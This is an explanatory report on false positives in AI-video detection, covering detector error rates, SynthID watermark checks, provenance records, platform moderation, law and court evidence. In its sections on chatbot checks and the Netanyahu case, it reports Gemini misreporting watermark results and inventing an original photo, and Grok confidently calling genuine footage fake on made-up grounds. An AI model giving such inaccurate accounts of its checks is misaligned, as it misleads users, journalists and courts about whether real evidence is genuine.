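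A simple model shows when advice protects genuine video. Suppose a viewer adopts the detector's verdict on a share *w* of clips and otherwise keeps their own. If *h* is the viewer's false positive rate and *m* the detector's, the combined rate is

$$(1-w)\,h + w\,m$$

A detector's advice lowers a viewer's false positive rate only if the detector's own rate is lower. If a viewer flags 33% of genuine clips and adopts the detector's verdict on a quarter of clips, then at the rates Liu and colleagues measured, D3 would raise the viewer's rate to 36% and WaveRep would lower it to 25%. WaveRep would also cut the share of fakes the viewer catches from 45% to 36%, because it misses most of them. Real viewers would not follow advice at random. They may follow it most when a clip already looks strange, which would make a wrong flag on a grainy or blurred genuine clip more harmful.

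Pooling several viewers' answers can correct individual mistakes if the viewers make different ones, but showing them all the same wrong score pushes them toward the same mistake. In the tests by Postiglione and colleagues, about six people judged each video separately. Pooling their answers, with more weight for people who were more accurate on other clips, cut the implied false positive rate from about 32% to 9% on DF40 and from about 21% to 5% on the home videos.

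Postiglione and colleagues recommend adding detectors to a pooled vote of human viewers, because people and detectors made different kinds of confident error. The pooled viewers' confident errors were mostly fakes they took for real, while the pooled detectors' were all genuine videos they flagged as fake. The combined vote made no confident errors. The gain is doubtful for genuine phone footage, however. Adding the detectors lowered the implied false positive rate on DF40 from 9% to about 6% but raised it from 5% to about 8% on the home videos, where the detectors alone had flagged more than half of the genuine clips.

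*Beyond AI advice* also favours combining independent human and machine judgements over showing people the machine's answer. A newsroom could keep the judgements independent by having an editor write down a verdict before opening the detector.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* says that detectors are not yet as accurate as forensic analysts and that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy on its collection. It bases the 90% figure on how often the people who labelled the collection agreed with each other.

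Three of the seven labellers were experienced in identifying AI-generated content, and four were machine learning interns. The team leader then rechecked a random sample, which included 243 videos, leaving out the leader's own labels. The leader disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, or 16 videos:

| Type of disagreement | Share of the sample | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| One said real, the other fake | 2.1% | 5 |
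| One said real, the other unknown | 3.7% | 9 |
| One said fake, the other unknown | 0.8% | 2 |

Disagreement was also below 10% for audio and images, hence the figure of 90%.

Two people who rely on the same misleading source will agree and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Unlike viewers in the experiments, the labellers could also search the web, read fact-checkers' articles and answer "unknown". The 90% is therefore a reasonable guess at how well people do when they can investigate, but it is almost no evidence of how well they judge a clip by eye.

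The sample gives a rough idea of how often people who investigate a genuine video wrongly call it fake. Slightly over half of the collection's videos are genuine, which suggests about 128 in the sample. If all five disputes between "real" and "fake" involved genuine videos, the false positive rate would be about 4%. Any genuine videos that both people called fake would raise it.

### What analysts do beyond looking

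To find the original video, the labellers searched for matching images, quotations from the clip or descriptions of the scene, then judged whether the source was trustworthy. When they found a full-length version, they compared it with the clip on social media.

The earliest copy of a video has usually been through fewer encoders, so oddities that appear only in later copies probably come from reposting. It may also show what someone later cropped or cut out. Its date rules out later events. If a video was online in March, a caption saying it shows a flood that June is false, though the footage may still be genuine.

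Analysts match a place with satellite pictures by things that are hard to move, such as rooflines, road markings and hills. Their estimate of the time comes from the sun's angle above the horizon. If an upright object of height *H* casts a shadow of length *L* on level ground, that angle is

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{H}{L}$$

If a 3-metre signpost casts a 3-metre shadow, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. On most days when the sun gets that high, it passes 45 degrees once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Weather records are a less precise check. A dry street during a recorded storm counts against the claimed date, but a shower can miss the nearest weather station.

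Other recordings of the same event are often the strongest evidence that a clip is genuine. An analyst can line up two phone videos using a sound both recorded, such as a bang, and then check whether the same people and vehicles pass the same points at the same moments from both angles. Someone faking one clip would have to match details in the other video that they may never have seen.

These methods also produce false positives. The *Deepfake-Eval-2024* labellers sometimes confused dubbing with lip-syncing. Dubbing replaces only the voice, so the dataset counts a dubbed video as real, whereas lip-syncing uses AI to change the mouth to fit new words. An analyst may also treat a failed search for other recordings as a sign of fabrication, even when only one person filmed the event. When the labellers could not tell from the sources or the picture whether a video was real, they marked it "unknown"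 and left it out of the dataset.

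## False positives from watermark checks and provenance labels

A watermark check searches only for the signal that a generator hides in its output, so grain, blur or blocky compression should not make a genuine video match. Yet Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported in October 2026 that Google's checker had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the tool.

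### How designers set the chance of a false match

Suppose a generator hides the same 32 bits (zeros and ones) in every video, and the checker tries to read 32 bits from whatever file it receives. A genuine video has no hidden bits, so the reading amounts to 32 coin tosses. If the checker declares a match when at least *k* of *n* bits agree with the company's sequence, luck alone produces a match with probability

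$$\text{FPR} = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}$$

The designer chooses *k*. Requiring all 32 bits would miss many real watermarks, because re-encoding flips some of them. The table shows the trade-off if each bit flips independently:

| Bits that must agree | Genuine videos that match by luck | Watermarks found if 10% of bits flip | Watermarks found if 20% of bits flip |
|---|---|---|---|
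| 26 of 32 | 1 in 3,700 | 96% | 54% |
| 28 of 32 | 1 in 104,000 | 79% | 20% |
| 30 of 32 | 1 in 8.1 million | 37% | 3% |

Google's SynthID watermark, introduced in 2023, may encode its signal differently, but it faces the same trade-off. For a 28-bit watermark with a tenth of its bits flipped, the likelihood ratio is about 82,000, compared with 24 for WaveRep on reposted video.

The coin-toss assumption can fail. The part that reads the bits is usually a neural network, and it might return similar bits for all dark, noisy clips. If those bits happen to resemble the company's sequence, these clips will match far more often than the formula predicts. A designer has to test the checker on many kinds of genuine footage as well as calculate the false positive rate with the formula.

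A checker may test a video in pieces, and each piece adds a chance of a false match. If the false match rate is 0.1% per piece and the errors are independent, a 90-second clip tested second by second has about a 9% chance of at least one false match. The limit for each piece must therefore be much stricter than the one intended for the whole clip.

### What a missing signal is worth

In October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can check an image or video. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) reports that the site recognises only the output of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Novak uploaded a picture made with Grok, which the site doesn't cover. It found no watermark and said a partner's AI was "unlikely" to have made the picture, but that another company's might have.

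Even a covered company's output can lose its signal. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for checks in its Gemini chatbot, says that many alterations can make a watermark undetectable. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union publication, reports that people have built tools they claim can remove it.

A user can learn little from a check that finds no watermark. If 40% of fakes come from participating companies and the check detects 79% of those, it detects about 32% of all fakes. If half the videos are fake, finding no watermark lowers the chance that a video is fake only from 50% to 41%.

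A watermark can last as an image is shared. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found SynthID in a hoax picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, even though people had been sharing screenshots of it.

### When a chatbot misreports the check

A genuine picture can get an "AI" verdict in three ways. The checker may detect a signal that isn't there, it may detect a real signal that a minor edit added, or a chatbot may misreport a correct result.

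Google added the SynthID check to Gemini in November 2025. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) describes an answer that combines the watermark check with Gemini's "own reasoning", so the user reads a chatbot's account of the result.

Lead Stories' *Warning* (Schenk, July 2026) describes a test of Gemini's SynthID check, which the fact-checking site ran after getting contradictory answers about one video. The team made a picture of a robot with Gemini and animated it, then took a photo and a short clip of a person with a phone. In each of four separate chats, they uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with a second file. Gemini repeated its first answer every time. A genuine clip uploaded after an AI clip got a positive result, and an AI clip uploaded after a genuine one got a negative result.

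Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. Until Google confirmed a worldwide fix on 16 July, the only safe method was to open a new chat for every file. A moderator or reporter checking a batch of files in one chat could have got a run of false positives because the first file was AI-made.

The case that The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes is harder to diagnose. In January the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, less than an hour after the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong composed. The reporters asked Gemini to check the White House picture three times on the same day:

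- Gemini first answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI, both in the posted file and in a copy the reporters had cropped and re-encoded.
- Later it called the picture an authentic photograph, made no mention of SynthID, and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
- In the last test it answered that SynthID showed the picture was not made with Google AI.

The picture was doctored, so none of these answers was a false positive on a genuine photograph. The chatbot was clearly wrong when it called the picture authentic. Its other two answers contradict each other, and the reporters couldn't tell whether it had reported a nonexistent watermark in the first or missed a real one in the last. Google's staff couldn't reproduce the first answer.

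Gemini can also add false claims to a correct match. Novak gave it an AI picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Gemini correctly identified the picture as AI, but claimed that only Grimace had been added and that the original dated from March 2024. Novak found no such photograph. The golf outing seems never to have happened, and the check provides no evidence that it did.

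### True matches for small edits

According to Google's help page, a SynthID match means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. The file could be a wholly invented scene or a real photograph with one corner retouched. In *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP's social media accounts is 'fictional'*, Full Fact could not tell from a picture's watermark whether AI had made all of it or had only edited a real one, possibly in a minor way.

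Ordinary phone editing can add a SynthID watermark to a photo. Android Authority's *Google Photos now has a foolproof way to watermark AI-edited images* (2025) reports that Google began adding SynthID to pictures edited with Reimagine, a generative tool in Google Photos. Some edits are too small to carry a detectable watermark, so whether an edited photo matches may depend on how many pixels the edit changed, which has little to do with whether it changed the photo's meaning.

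Gemini reports which portions of a video contain the watermark, though not necessarily throughout. If an editor adds a two-second AI title card to genuine footage of a protest, the check should report a match for that portion. That match is correct, but calling the whole protest video AI-generated because of it is a false positive.

In May 2024 Meta began marking posts "Made with AI", and photographers soon found the label on real photographs. One of them, former White House photographer Pete Souza, suspected that a change to the cropping tool in Adobe's software was the cause. The labels relied mainly on metadata, the descriptive data that software stores in a file. MSPowerUser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content* describes Meta's system as using both metadata and watermarks.

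Meta acknowledged that minor retouching with AI tools could trigger the label. In July 2024 it changed the wording to "AI info". In September it moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept it in plain view for AI-generated content.

Much of the problem was the label's wording. The metadata could correctly record that an AI tool had been used on the file, but "Made with AI" implied that the scene was synthetic. The label could have distinguished between the two, because a standard that news photographers use, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), has separate codes for media that AI created and media that it only edited. The 2024 changes make a false accusation less likely, but they also make it easier to miss an AI edit that alters the meaning.

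To discredit a genuine clip, someone could run it through a participating company's AI editor, ask for a trivial change and circulate the result. Every check of that copy would correctly find a watermark. The best defence is an earlier copy without the watermark.

### Matches that may be wrong

Showing that a match is wrong requires ruling out both a small AI edit and a misreport. Neither of the two best-known cases quite rules out both.

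Berg (2026), a photojournalist, describes a false positive in *Novel Vulnerability Report*. Berg took a photograph with a Canon camera and edited it in Adobe Lightroom, adjusting the exposure and using masks to edit selected areas separately. Berg used no generative tools, and a signed record listed the edits. Gemini still answered that Google AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the image.

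Berg thinks the checker mistook sharp texture and the edges of the masks for signs of AI. That would be an odd error for a tool that searches for one known signal, though a neural network that reads the signal could conceivably make it. Gemini produced part of the report's analysis, and that part is poor evidence because a chatbot can't reliably explain why a separate tool returned a match. Berg sent Google one photograph, and its AI vulnerability reporting programme rejected the submission.

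Berg proposed that the checker read the signed record whenever it finds a watermark. It's unclear whether Gemini had read the record. Berg keeps these records in Adobe's cloud, and Google now states on its help page that Gemini doesn't support records stored separately from the file.

The five images in Full Fact's investigation are stronger evidence because there were several and Google changed its tool afterwards. But the case depends on the posters' own accounts, and a politician may not know that an assistant brightened a photo with an AI tool. The watermark match would then be correct. Google's update makes a fault in the tool more likely, but does not show whether the fault was in the watermark reader or in how the tool reported small edits.

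### Checks on re-encoded video

Nearly all these cases concern still images. The exception is the phone clip that Lead Stories filmed, which Gemini misreported because of the order of the uploads. Lead Stories uploaded that clip as recorded, before any platform had compressed it.

In principle, re-encoding a genuine video should not create a match, because compression works independently of the secret signal. Re-encoding should mainly cause missed fakes. There is some evidence that SynthID survives upload to a platform in video too. Full Fact found the watermark in both the picture and the sound of four AI videos, circulating on Facebook, that appeared to show Muslims praying in British streets. These four detections don't measure how often the check flags genuine reposts.

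An outsider would struggle to measure that rate through Gemini. If a tester checks *n* genuine clips and finds no false matches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clips, and confirming one below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Google's help page allows each user roughly ten video checks a day, so one user would need a month for the smaller test and about 82 years for the larger. Google could run either test on its own servers.

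### What signed records can do for genuine footage

A provenance record that a phone signs while filming is much stronger evidence than a low detector score that a clip is genuine. It doesn't prove that the scene happened, because someone can use the phone to film a screen playing a fake video.

A provenance record usually contains a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes when the file does. When a platform re-encodes an upload, the old hash no longer matches. The platform can check the original record and sign a new one that lists the re-encoding, or it can drop the record, which leaves the video with no provenance information. If software keeps the old record without updating it, the check fails.

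A failed provenance check can look like evidence of tampering. Google's help page lists several harmless reasons why Gemini may report a provenance record as invalid, including a bug in the app that wrote it and a product missing from C2PA's approved list. Gemini also requires version 2.2 or later of the C2PA standard, so a genuine, unaltered video signed by older camera software could produce a worrying message.

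Many cameras don't attach signed provenance records to their files. According to TechYes' *Google synthid c2pa content credentials expansion*, Google's Pixel 10 phones already embedded these records in photos, and the company announced that its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones would add them to video and that Meta would use them to label camera-captured media on Instagram. Footage from older devices can't gain a capture record afterwards. For such files, Google Photos may show an "AI info" section in place of the signed history. Ordinary metadata is a weak substitute, since Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* notes that anyone can modify IPTC metadata.

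Wider use of signing will make unsigned footage look more suspicious. Suppose half of all videos are fake, no fake has a valid capture record, and 2% of genuine videos reach the viewer with one. An unsigned video then has about a 50.5% chance of being fake, barely more than the 50% chance for any video. If 90% of genuine videos arrive signed, that chance rises to about 91%. Viewers would then have good statistical reason to doubt the remaining genuine videos, which come from old phones, cheap dashcams and apps that strip the data, even though they are as authentic as before.

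## What false positives mean for platform moderation

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 videos, 1% of them fake, and checks them all with WaveRep. At a 1% false positive rate, WaveRep caught 14.1% of fakes, more than any other detector Liu and colleagues tested. At those rates, it would correctly flag 1,410 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine videos. About 12% of the 11,310 flagged videos would be fake.

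Meta receives about a billion video uploads a day. At the same rates, the detector would flag about 11.3 million of them. If each took three minutes to review, Meta would need roughly 70,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, and they would never see the 86% of fakes that the detector missed.

Raising the threshold until 90% of flags are correct is not realistic. If 1% of videos are fake, the detector would have to flag fakes at 891 times the rate it flags genuine videos. Even if WaveRep still caught 14.1% of fakes, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 6,300 genuine videos.

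### Checking only reported videos

A platform can get better results from the same detector by running it only on videos that users have reported, because a larger share of those are fake. Fact-checkers' figures give a rough idea of that share. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Chopra's *What's real anymore?* (2026) reports that the news agency AFP published more than 500 debunks in the first month of the Iran war, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them involved AI.

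These shares are probably higher than the share among user reports, because professionals chose what to check and AFP's figure leaves out claims that proved true. The table shows what WaveRep's measured rates would give:

| Videos checked | Share that are fake | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 uploads | 0.1% | 141 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 uploads | 1% | 1,410 | 9,900 | 12% |
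| 10,000 reported videos | 10% | 141 | 90 | 61% |
| 10,000 reported videos | 20% | 282 | 80 | 78% |
| 10,000 reported videos | 50% | 705 | 50 | 93% |

Platforms could also use popularity as a filter. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This is one expert's estimate, and "fake" may include more than AI video.

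The lower rows of the table are optimistic because they assume the detector still flags only 1% of the genuine videos. People tend to report clips that look odd, and a detector may be more likely to flag those same clips. If the false positive rate among reported videos were 5%, precision at a 20% base rate would fall from 78% to 41%. People can also organise to report a genuine video they want removed, which fills the queue with genuine footage.

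### What each response costs the uploader

Whether 12% or even 78% is good enough depends on what the platform does next. If *p* is the precision, *B* the good done by acting on a fake and *H* the harm done by acting on a genuine video, acting does more good than harm when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{B}$$

At 12% precision, acting on flagged videos does more good than harm overall only if acting on a fake does at least seven times as much good as acting on a genuine video does harm. At 78% precision, the benefit needs to be only 0.28 times the harm.

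Sending a video to a human reviewer does almost no harm as long as the video stays visible during the review. But a reviewer who only watches the clip won't correct many of the mistakes. Viewers in the experiment by Xue and colleagues caught about 62% of fakes and doubted about 37% of genuine clips. Reviewers with those rates would uphold about 870 of the 1,410 correct flags and 3,660 of the 9,900 wrong ones, which raises precision from 12% to only 19%. That assumes their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. To do much better, they would have to trace where the video came from, which takes longer than three minutes.

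When a platform wrongly labels a genuine video as synthetic, the video stays up and the uploader can dispute the label in a caption or comment. The label still harms a witness who depends on being believed, and screenshots of it remain after any correction.

Reduced reach is harder to notice, since the uploader may see only a low view count. A platform can restore reach later, but by then most people have stopped looking for news of the event.

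Removal is the most harmful response to a false positive. The audience loses genuine footage, the uploader may receive an account penalty, and investigators lose a copy they could have compared with others.

### What the platforms do

The most detailed public account of these choices concerns Meta. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, deals with a fake that Meta left up. The fake was a 23-second clip of ruined buildings in Haifa that, according to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), carried the text "Live now - Haifa".

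Meta has three labels for manipulated media. Its systems automatically add the mildest, "AI Info", but only to still images, using metadata that AI tools leave in the file. Videos get that label if the uploader discloses the use of AI or if Meta's policy staff step in. Only those staff can apply the other two, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", after a human review. They reserve these labels for material that is likely to deceive the public on an important matter and shows reliable signs of alteration.

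Meta does not label video on a detector's score alone, which protects genuine uploads. But a commercial tool's false positive could still influence the decision, because Meta's staff consider outside sources they find credible, including fact-checkers who cite an AI detection model.

None of the three labels automatically reduces a post's reach, although people who try to share it may see a warning first. Outside the United States, Meta's systems send suspected misinformation to independent fact-checkers, and some of those systems reduce its reach while it waits for review. This can matter a good deal for genuine footage, because fact-checkers can't review everything in the queue. The Haifa clip entered the queue the day it was posted, and nobody ever reviewed it.

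Appeals are slow. One of the people who reported the Haifa clip went through Meta's internal appeals and then to the Oversight Board, which ruled on 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the clip appeared on 15 June 2025. An uploader whose real war footage was wrongly labeled could not wait that long.

Chopra reports that X announced it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post AI war videos without a label. A false positive would cost a creator three months of income from the programme. X also relies on Community Notes, and a post's author can ask for another review of a note.

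YouTube and TikTok both require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made scenes. When YouTube introduced its rule in 2024, it said it might add a label itself if a creator had not. That year, TikTok began automatically labeling some uploads based on their C2PA records. All four companies let users appeal removals, but it is less clear how an uploader can get a mistaken AI label removed. None of them appears to publish a false positive rate for AI-generated video.

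### What the law provides for mistakes

Since 19 May 2026, the US Take It Down Act (2025) has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers both real recordings and AI forgeries, so platforms seldom have to decide whether AI made a video, and a detector's false positives matter little. Platforms are more likely to err by removing a lawful video because of a false request. The Act shields them from liability for good-faith removals, even of lawful material, and gives uploaders no counter-notice procedure.

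The EU's AI Act puts its transparency duties on the makers and users of AI systems. Makers must ensure that their systems' output is marked in a machine-readable way, except for tools that only assist with standard editing. Since 2 August 2026, businesses and other professional users have had to disclose deepfakes they make. The Act has no procedure for people whose genuine videos are labeled as AI by mistake.

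The EU's Digital Services Act gives uploaders ways to challenge a platform that wrongly treats a genuine video as synthetic. A platform that removes a video or reduces its visibility must tell the uploader why and whether it used automated tools. It must accept complaints for at least six months and can't leave decisions on them to software alone. The uploader can then take the dispute to an independent body. Very small companies are exempt from most of these duties. A label that leaves a video's reach unchanged may also fall outside these rights, which mainly concern removals, restrictions and suspensions. Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but these figures aren't specific to synthetic media detection.

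India's rules put the most pressure on detectors. Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 require large platforms to ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic material prominently. They also cut the time to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. The rules exempt routine editing and name noise reduction and compression as examples, as long as they don't change the meaning. However, a detector's score doesn't distinguish exempt processing from a fabricated scene.

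In India, a large platform that removes a video on its own initiative should give the uploader notice and a chance to dispute the decision. But a platform risks losing its legal protection if it knowingly lets unlabelled fakes through, and risks very little if it labels a genuine video by mistake. A cautious company would therefore set a low detection threshold and accept more false positives.

### Genuine footage called fake

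On 12 March 2026, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a press briefing while rumours of his death were circulating. Viewers shared a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers. Forensic researchers explained that light on his palm had created the apparent extra finger, but the correction reached far fewer people. Three days later Netanyahu posted the café video, in which he held up both hands for the camera.

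People on X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether the video was real. Grok called it "100% sure" an "advanced AI deepfake", in a reply reproduced by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Its reasons had little to do with the picture. It argued that a prime minister would not discuss military operations in a public café and claimed that nobody had reported such an event. Users also shared Hive's score of 96.9%, Blachez and colleagues reported.

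Several checks suggested that the video was genuine. According to CP24 (2026), Reuters matched the café's interior to older images and dated the visit from photos and videos the café had posted. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, found the same beams and shelves in a designer's video from September 2025. GetReal Security, a company Farid co-founded, found no signs of AI in the picture or the sound.

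V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, who ran the tests of pooled human and machine judgements, got mixed results from their own analysis of the video. But they established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics claimed. The detectors contradicted each other, and the location and date settled whether the video was genuine.

On 17 March Netanyahu posted a clip with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee. NDTV reports that Grok described it to a user as "satirical AI-generated content" and linked it to the café video and the death rumours. The Indian fact-checker BOOM describes a loop in which each new recording gave people something else to call fake.

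Earlier that month, Grok had made a similar mistake about an event with no political stakes. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok insisted a real photo of a fire near Glasgow Central Station was made with AI, and told users that genuine video of the fire came from Tel Aviv.

Mother Jones (2026) reports that Grok has also made the opposite error, identifying AI-generated war content as real. This matters because users on X have adopted Grok as a fact-checker, although that was not its main purpose (DFRLab, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025).

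In the third case, somebody misused a forensic tool. On 9 March 2026 The New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement of a new supreme leader. An X account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed the photo was fabricated. The account's evidence, described in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026), included an error level analysis, which compresses an image again and looks for areas that change by different amounts.

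The account had run the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with Instagram's buttons and text still in the frame. Taking a screenshot adds compression marks that have no bearing on whether the original photo is real. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. The newspaper replied that the analysis misrepresented how image compression normally works, but by then many Iranians abroad had accepted the claim.

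### The liar's dividend

Errors like these add to the liar's dividend, because they help people dismiss genuine recordings. For example, Crouse reports in *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real* that Donald Trump blamed AI for a video his own staff had described as real. People can cast doubt on a recording without proving it is fake, and a detector's false positive gives them a plausible reason with a precise-looking number.

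Viewers can easily misread a detector's score as the probability that a clip is fake. Suppose a viewer thinks that one war clip in five is fake. In the Purdue test of 2025, Hive caught 34% of fakes and flagged 9% of genuine videos, a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. A flag from Hive should then raise the viewer's estimate from 20% to about 48%. A very high score may justify a somewhat higher estimate, but a viewer who misreads a score of 96.9% this way will be almost certain that the clip is fake.

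People can also seek out false positives. If someone runs a genuine video through ten tools that each flag 5% of genuine videos, and the tools' errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one flags it. They can then post only that result. Detection tools often disagree. In the NewsGuard audit, at least one of the five tools differed from the others on 35 of the 45 images.

Better detectors would weaken this tactic but not end it, because people also fabricate evidence. anlen and Alimardani describe the case of Erfan Kouchari, who photographed the aftermath of a strike on a Tehran square on 1 March. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photos, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and claimed that all the photos were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps doubted that they were real forensic output, and one thought AI had generated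 them.

Kouchari published his original files alongside the edited versions, which showed the same people in the same positions but were more heavily processed. A second photographer had captured the scene seconds later from another position. Kouchari's post got 615 likes before he deleted it. He wrote that he did not expect even raw files to persuade his accusers.

Fakes also add to this kind of doubt, because the more of them people see, the more reasonable it becomes to suspect any clip, including a genuine one. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), called this a risk that "cuts both ways".

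### The case for automated flagging, and the reply

Fakes spread faster than people can check them. Chopra describes an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa collapsing that had 10 million views on X and no Community Note 20 hours after it was posted. The note appeared a few hours later, when the video had more than 12 million views. Meta's systems never sent the Haifa clip to a human moderator, despite nine reports from six users, and it reached more than 700,000 views.

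An imperfect detector would help moderators if platforms used it only to choose which videos to review first. In the example of a million uploads, about 12 in every 100 videos that WaveRep flags are fake, compared with one in every 100 uploads overall.

The Oversight Board recommends that Meta strengthen its detection tools and apply High Risk labels far more often, with automated systems passing cases to the staff who apply them. It considers a label much less intrusive than removal. Some members would also reduce the reach of labelled posts during armed conflicts.

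Meta replied on 8 May 2026. It declined to create a separate standard for AI content and was still assessing whether it could apply the High Risk labels more often, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Mansour, who co-chairs the Board. Mansour complains that earlier recommendations have spent more than two years under assessment.

Critics of automated labelling can point out that most fakes would go unlabelled. Lin and colleagues warn that platforms that adopt detectors or labels could falsely reassure users that unmarked content is trustworthy. If 1% of videos are fake, a video that passes a check with WaveRep's error rates still has a 0.87% chance of being fake, so a missing label is almost no evidence that a video is genuine.

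False positives would also be more common in footage of wars and disasters. Such footage is often dark, shaky and repeatedly reposted, and several detectors do badly on material like that. The person who filmed it may have no second recording and, during an internet shutdown, no way to answer an accusation that it is fake. anlen and Alimardani report that Iran's connectivity fell to 1% of its normal level during the war.

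A platform can reduce both problems by looking at more than the video. The page that posted the Haifa clip claimed to be a news source and had 161,000 followers. The clip's caption strung together headlines and unrelated hashtags. When the Board asked about the page, Meta investigated, found fake identities and artificial engagement, and disabled three accounts, which removed the page. The Board thinks Meta could have prevented the harm by enforcing its rules against these practices earlier.

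Evidence about an account doesn't depend on grain, codecs or a phone's noise reduction, so it can correct a detector's mistakes. If suspicious account behaviour were ten times as common among people who post fakes as among other uploaders, and unrelated to the detector's errors, a WaveRep flag on a video from a suspicious account would have a precision of about 59% instead of 12%. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and a real witness who opens an anonymous account to post one clip may also look suspicious.

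## What false positives mean for video evidence in court

A false positive can hurt either side in a trial. A defendant can use it to attack genuine footage of a crime, and a prosecutor can use it to attack a genuine clip that supports an alibi. Unlike a platform, a court has to judge one particular video, and it usually has other evidence about where that video came from.

### What a flag should do to a judge's estimate

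Suppose a judge thinks, based on all the other evidence, that there is a 10% chance a video is fake, or odds of 1 to 9. If a detector then flags the video, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the detector's likelihood ratio, which is its true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

At its released threshold, D3 flagged 73.9% of the fakes and 43.9% of the genuine clips in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 0.739 / 0.439, or about 1.7. If a judge initially thinks a clip has a 10% chance of being fake, a flag changes the odds from 1:9 to 1.7:9, so the judge's estimate should rise to about 16%.

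WaveRep caught 14.1% of the fakes when its threshold was set to flag 1% of the genuine clips. It is therefore about 14 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine clip, so a flag should raise a 10% estimate that a clip is fake to about 61%, or odds of 14 to 9.

An expert on detectors can testify about the likelihood ratio but has no special knowledge of the starting estimate of how likely the video is to be fake, which depends on the witnesses, the parties' motives and the rest of the case. An expert who tells a jury that a video is "61% likely to be fake" has therefore chosen a starting estimate that the jury should choose.

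A clean result also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of fakes the detector passes divided by the share of genuine clips it passes. For D3 this is 0.261 / 0.561, or about 0.47, which lowers a 10% suspicion that a clip is fake to about 5%. For WaveRep it is 0.87, which lowers the suspicion only to about 9%. A clean result from D3 would therefore help someone defending genuine footage more than one from WaveRep, even though WaveRep's flags are much stronger evidence.

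### Why a benchmark rate may not fit the exhibit

Those ratios come from the clips that Liu and colleagues chose. Even for those clips, WaveRep's ratio is imprecise, because only about 30 genuine clips score above the 1% threshold. Allowing for chance, the true false positive rate at that threshold could be from about 0.7% to 1.4%, which puts the ratio between 10 and 20 and the judge's new estimate between 53% and 69%.

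Differences between the exhibit and the benchmark can matter much more. D3 may have flagged about 73% of the genuine clips that showed camera effects, almost the same as the share of fakes it caught. If so, a flag on a grainy night recording would be almost no evidence that the recording is fake.

The strength of a flag as evidence also depends on the kind of fake alleged. D3 and WaveRep both did worst on real footage that a generator had extended. If the allegation is that somebody added a few seconds to a real recording, the average ratio probably overstates how strongly a flag supports it.

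Postiglione and colleagues tested 95 detectors on face-swapped and genuine clips that volunteers had filmed at home. The detectors' average accuracy was 53.7%, and the published scores imply that a typical one caught about 53% of the fakes and flagged about 45% of the genuine clips. A flag was therefore only about 1.2 times as likely on a fake as on a genuine clip, so it would raise a 10% suspicion that a clip is fake to between 11% and 12%.

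The team ran that test after a US judge sent them a real video of himself chopping wood and asked for a deepfake of it. They swapped the face, and the detectors failed to recognise the result as fake. The team suspected this was because the camera moved and zoomed, and the face was small and often partly hidden. Videos that people film on their phones and bring to court often have these features.

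The calculation also goes wrong if the judge counts the same evidence twice. A judge may suspect a video because it looks blurred, and a detector may flag it for the same blur. Multiplying the judge's starting odds by the detector's full likelihood ratio then overstates the probability that the video is fake, because those odds already reflect the blur.

### How US courts admit video and expert tools

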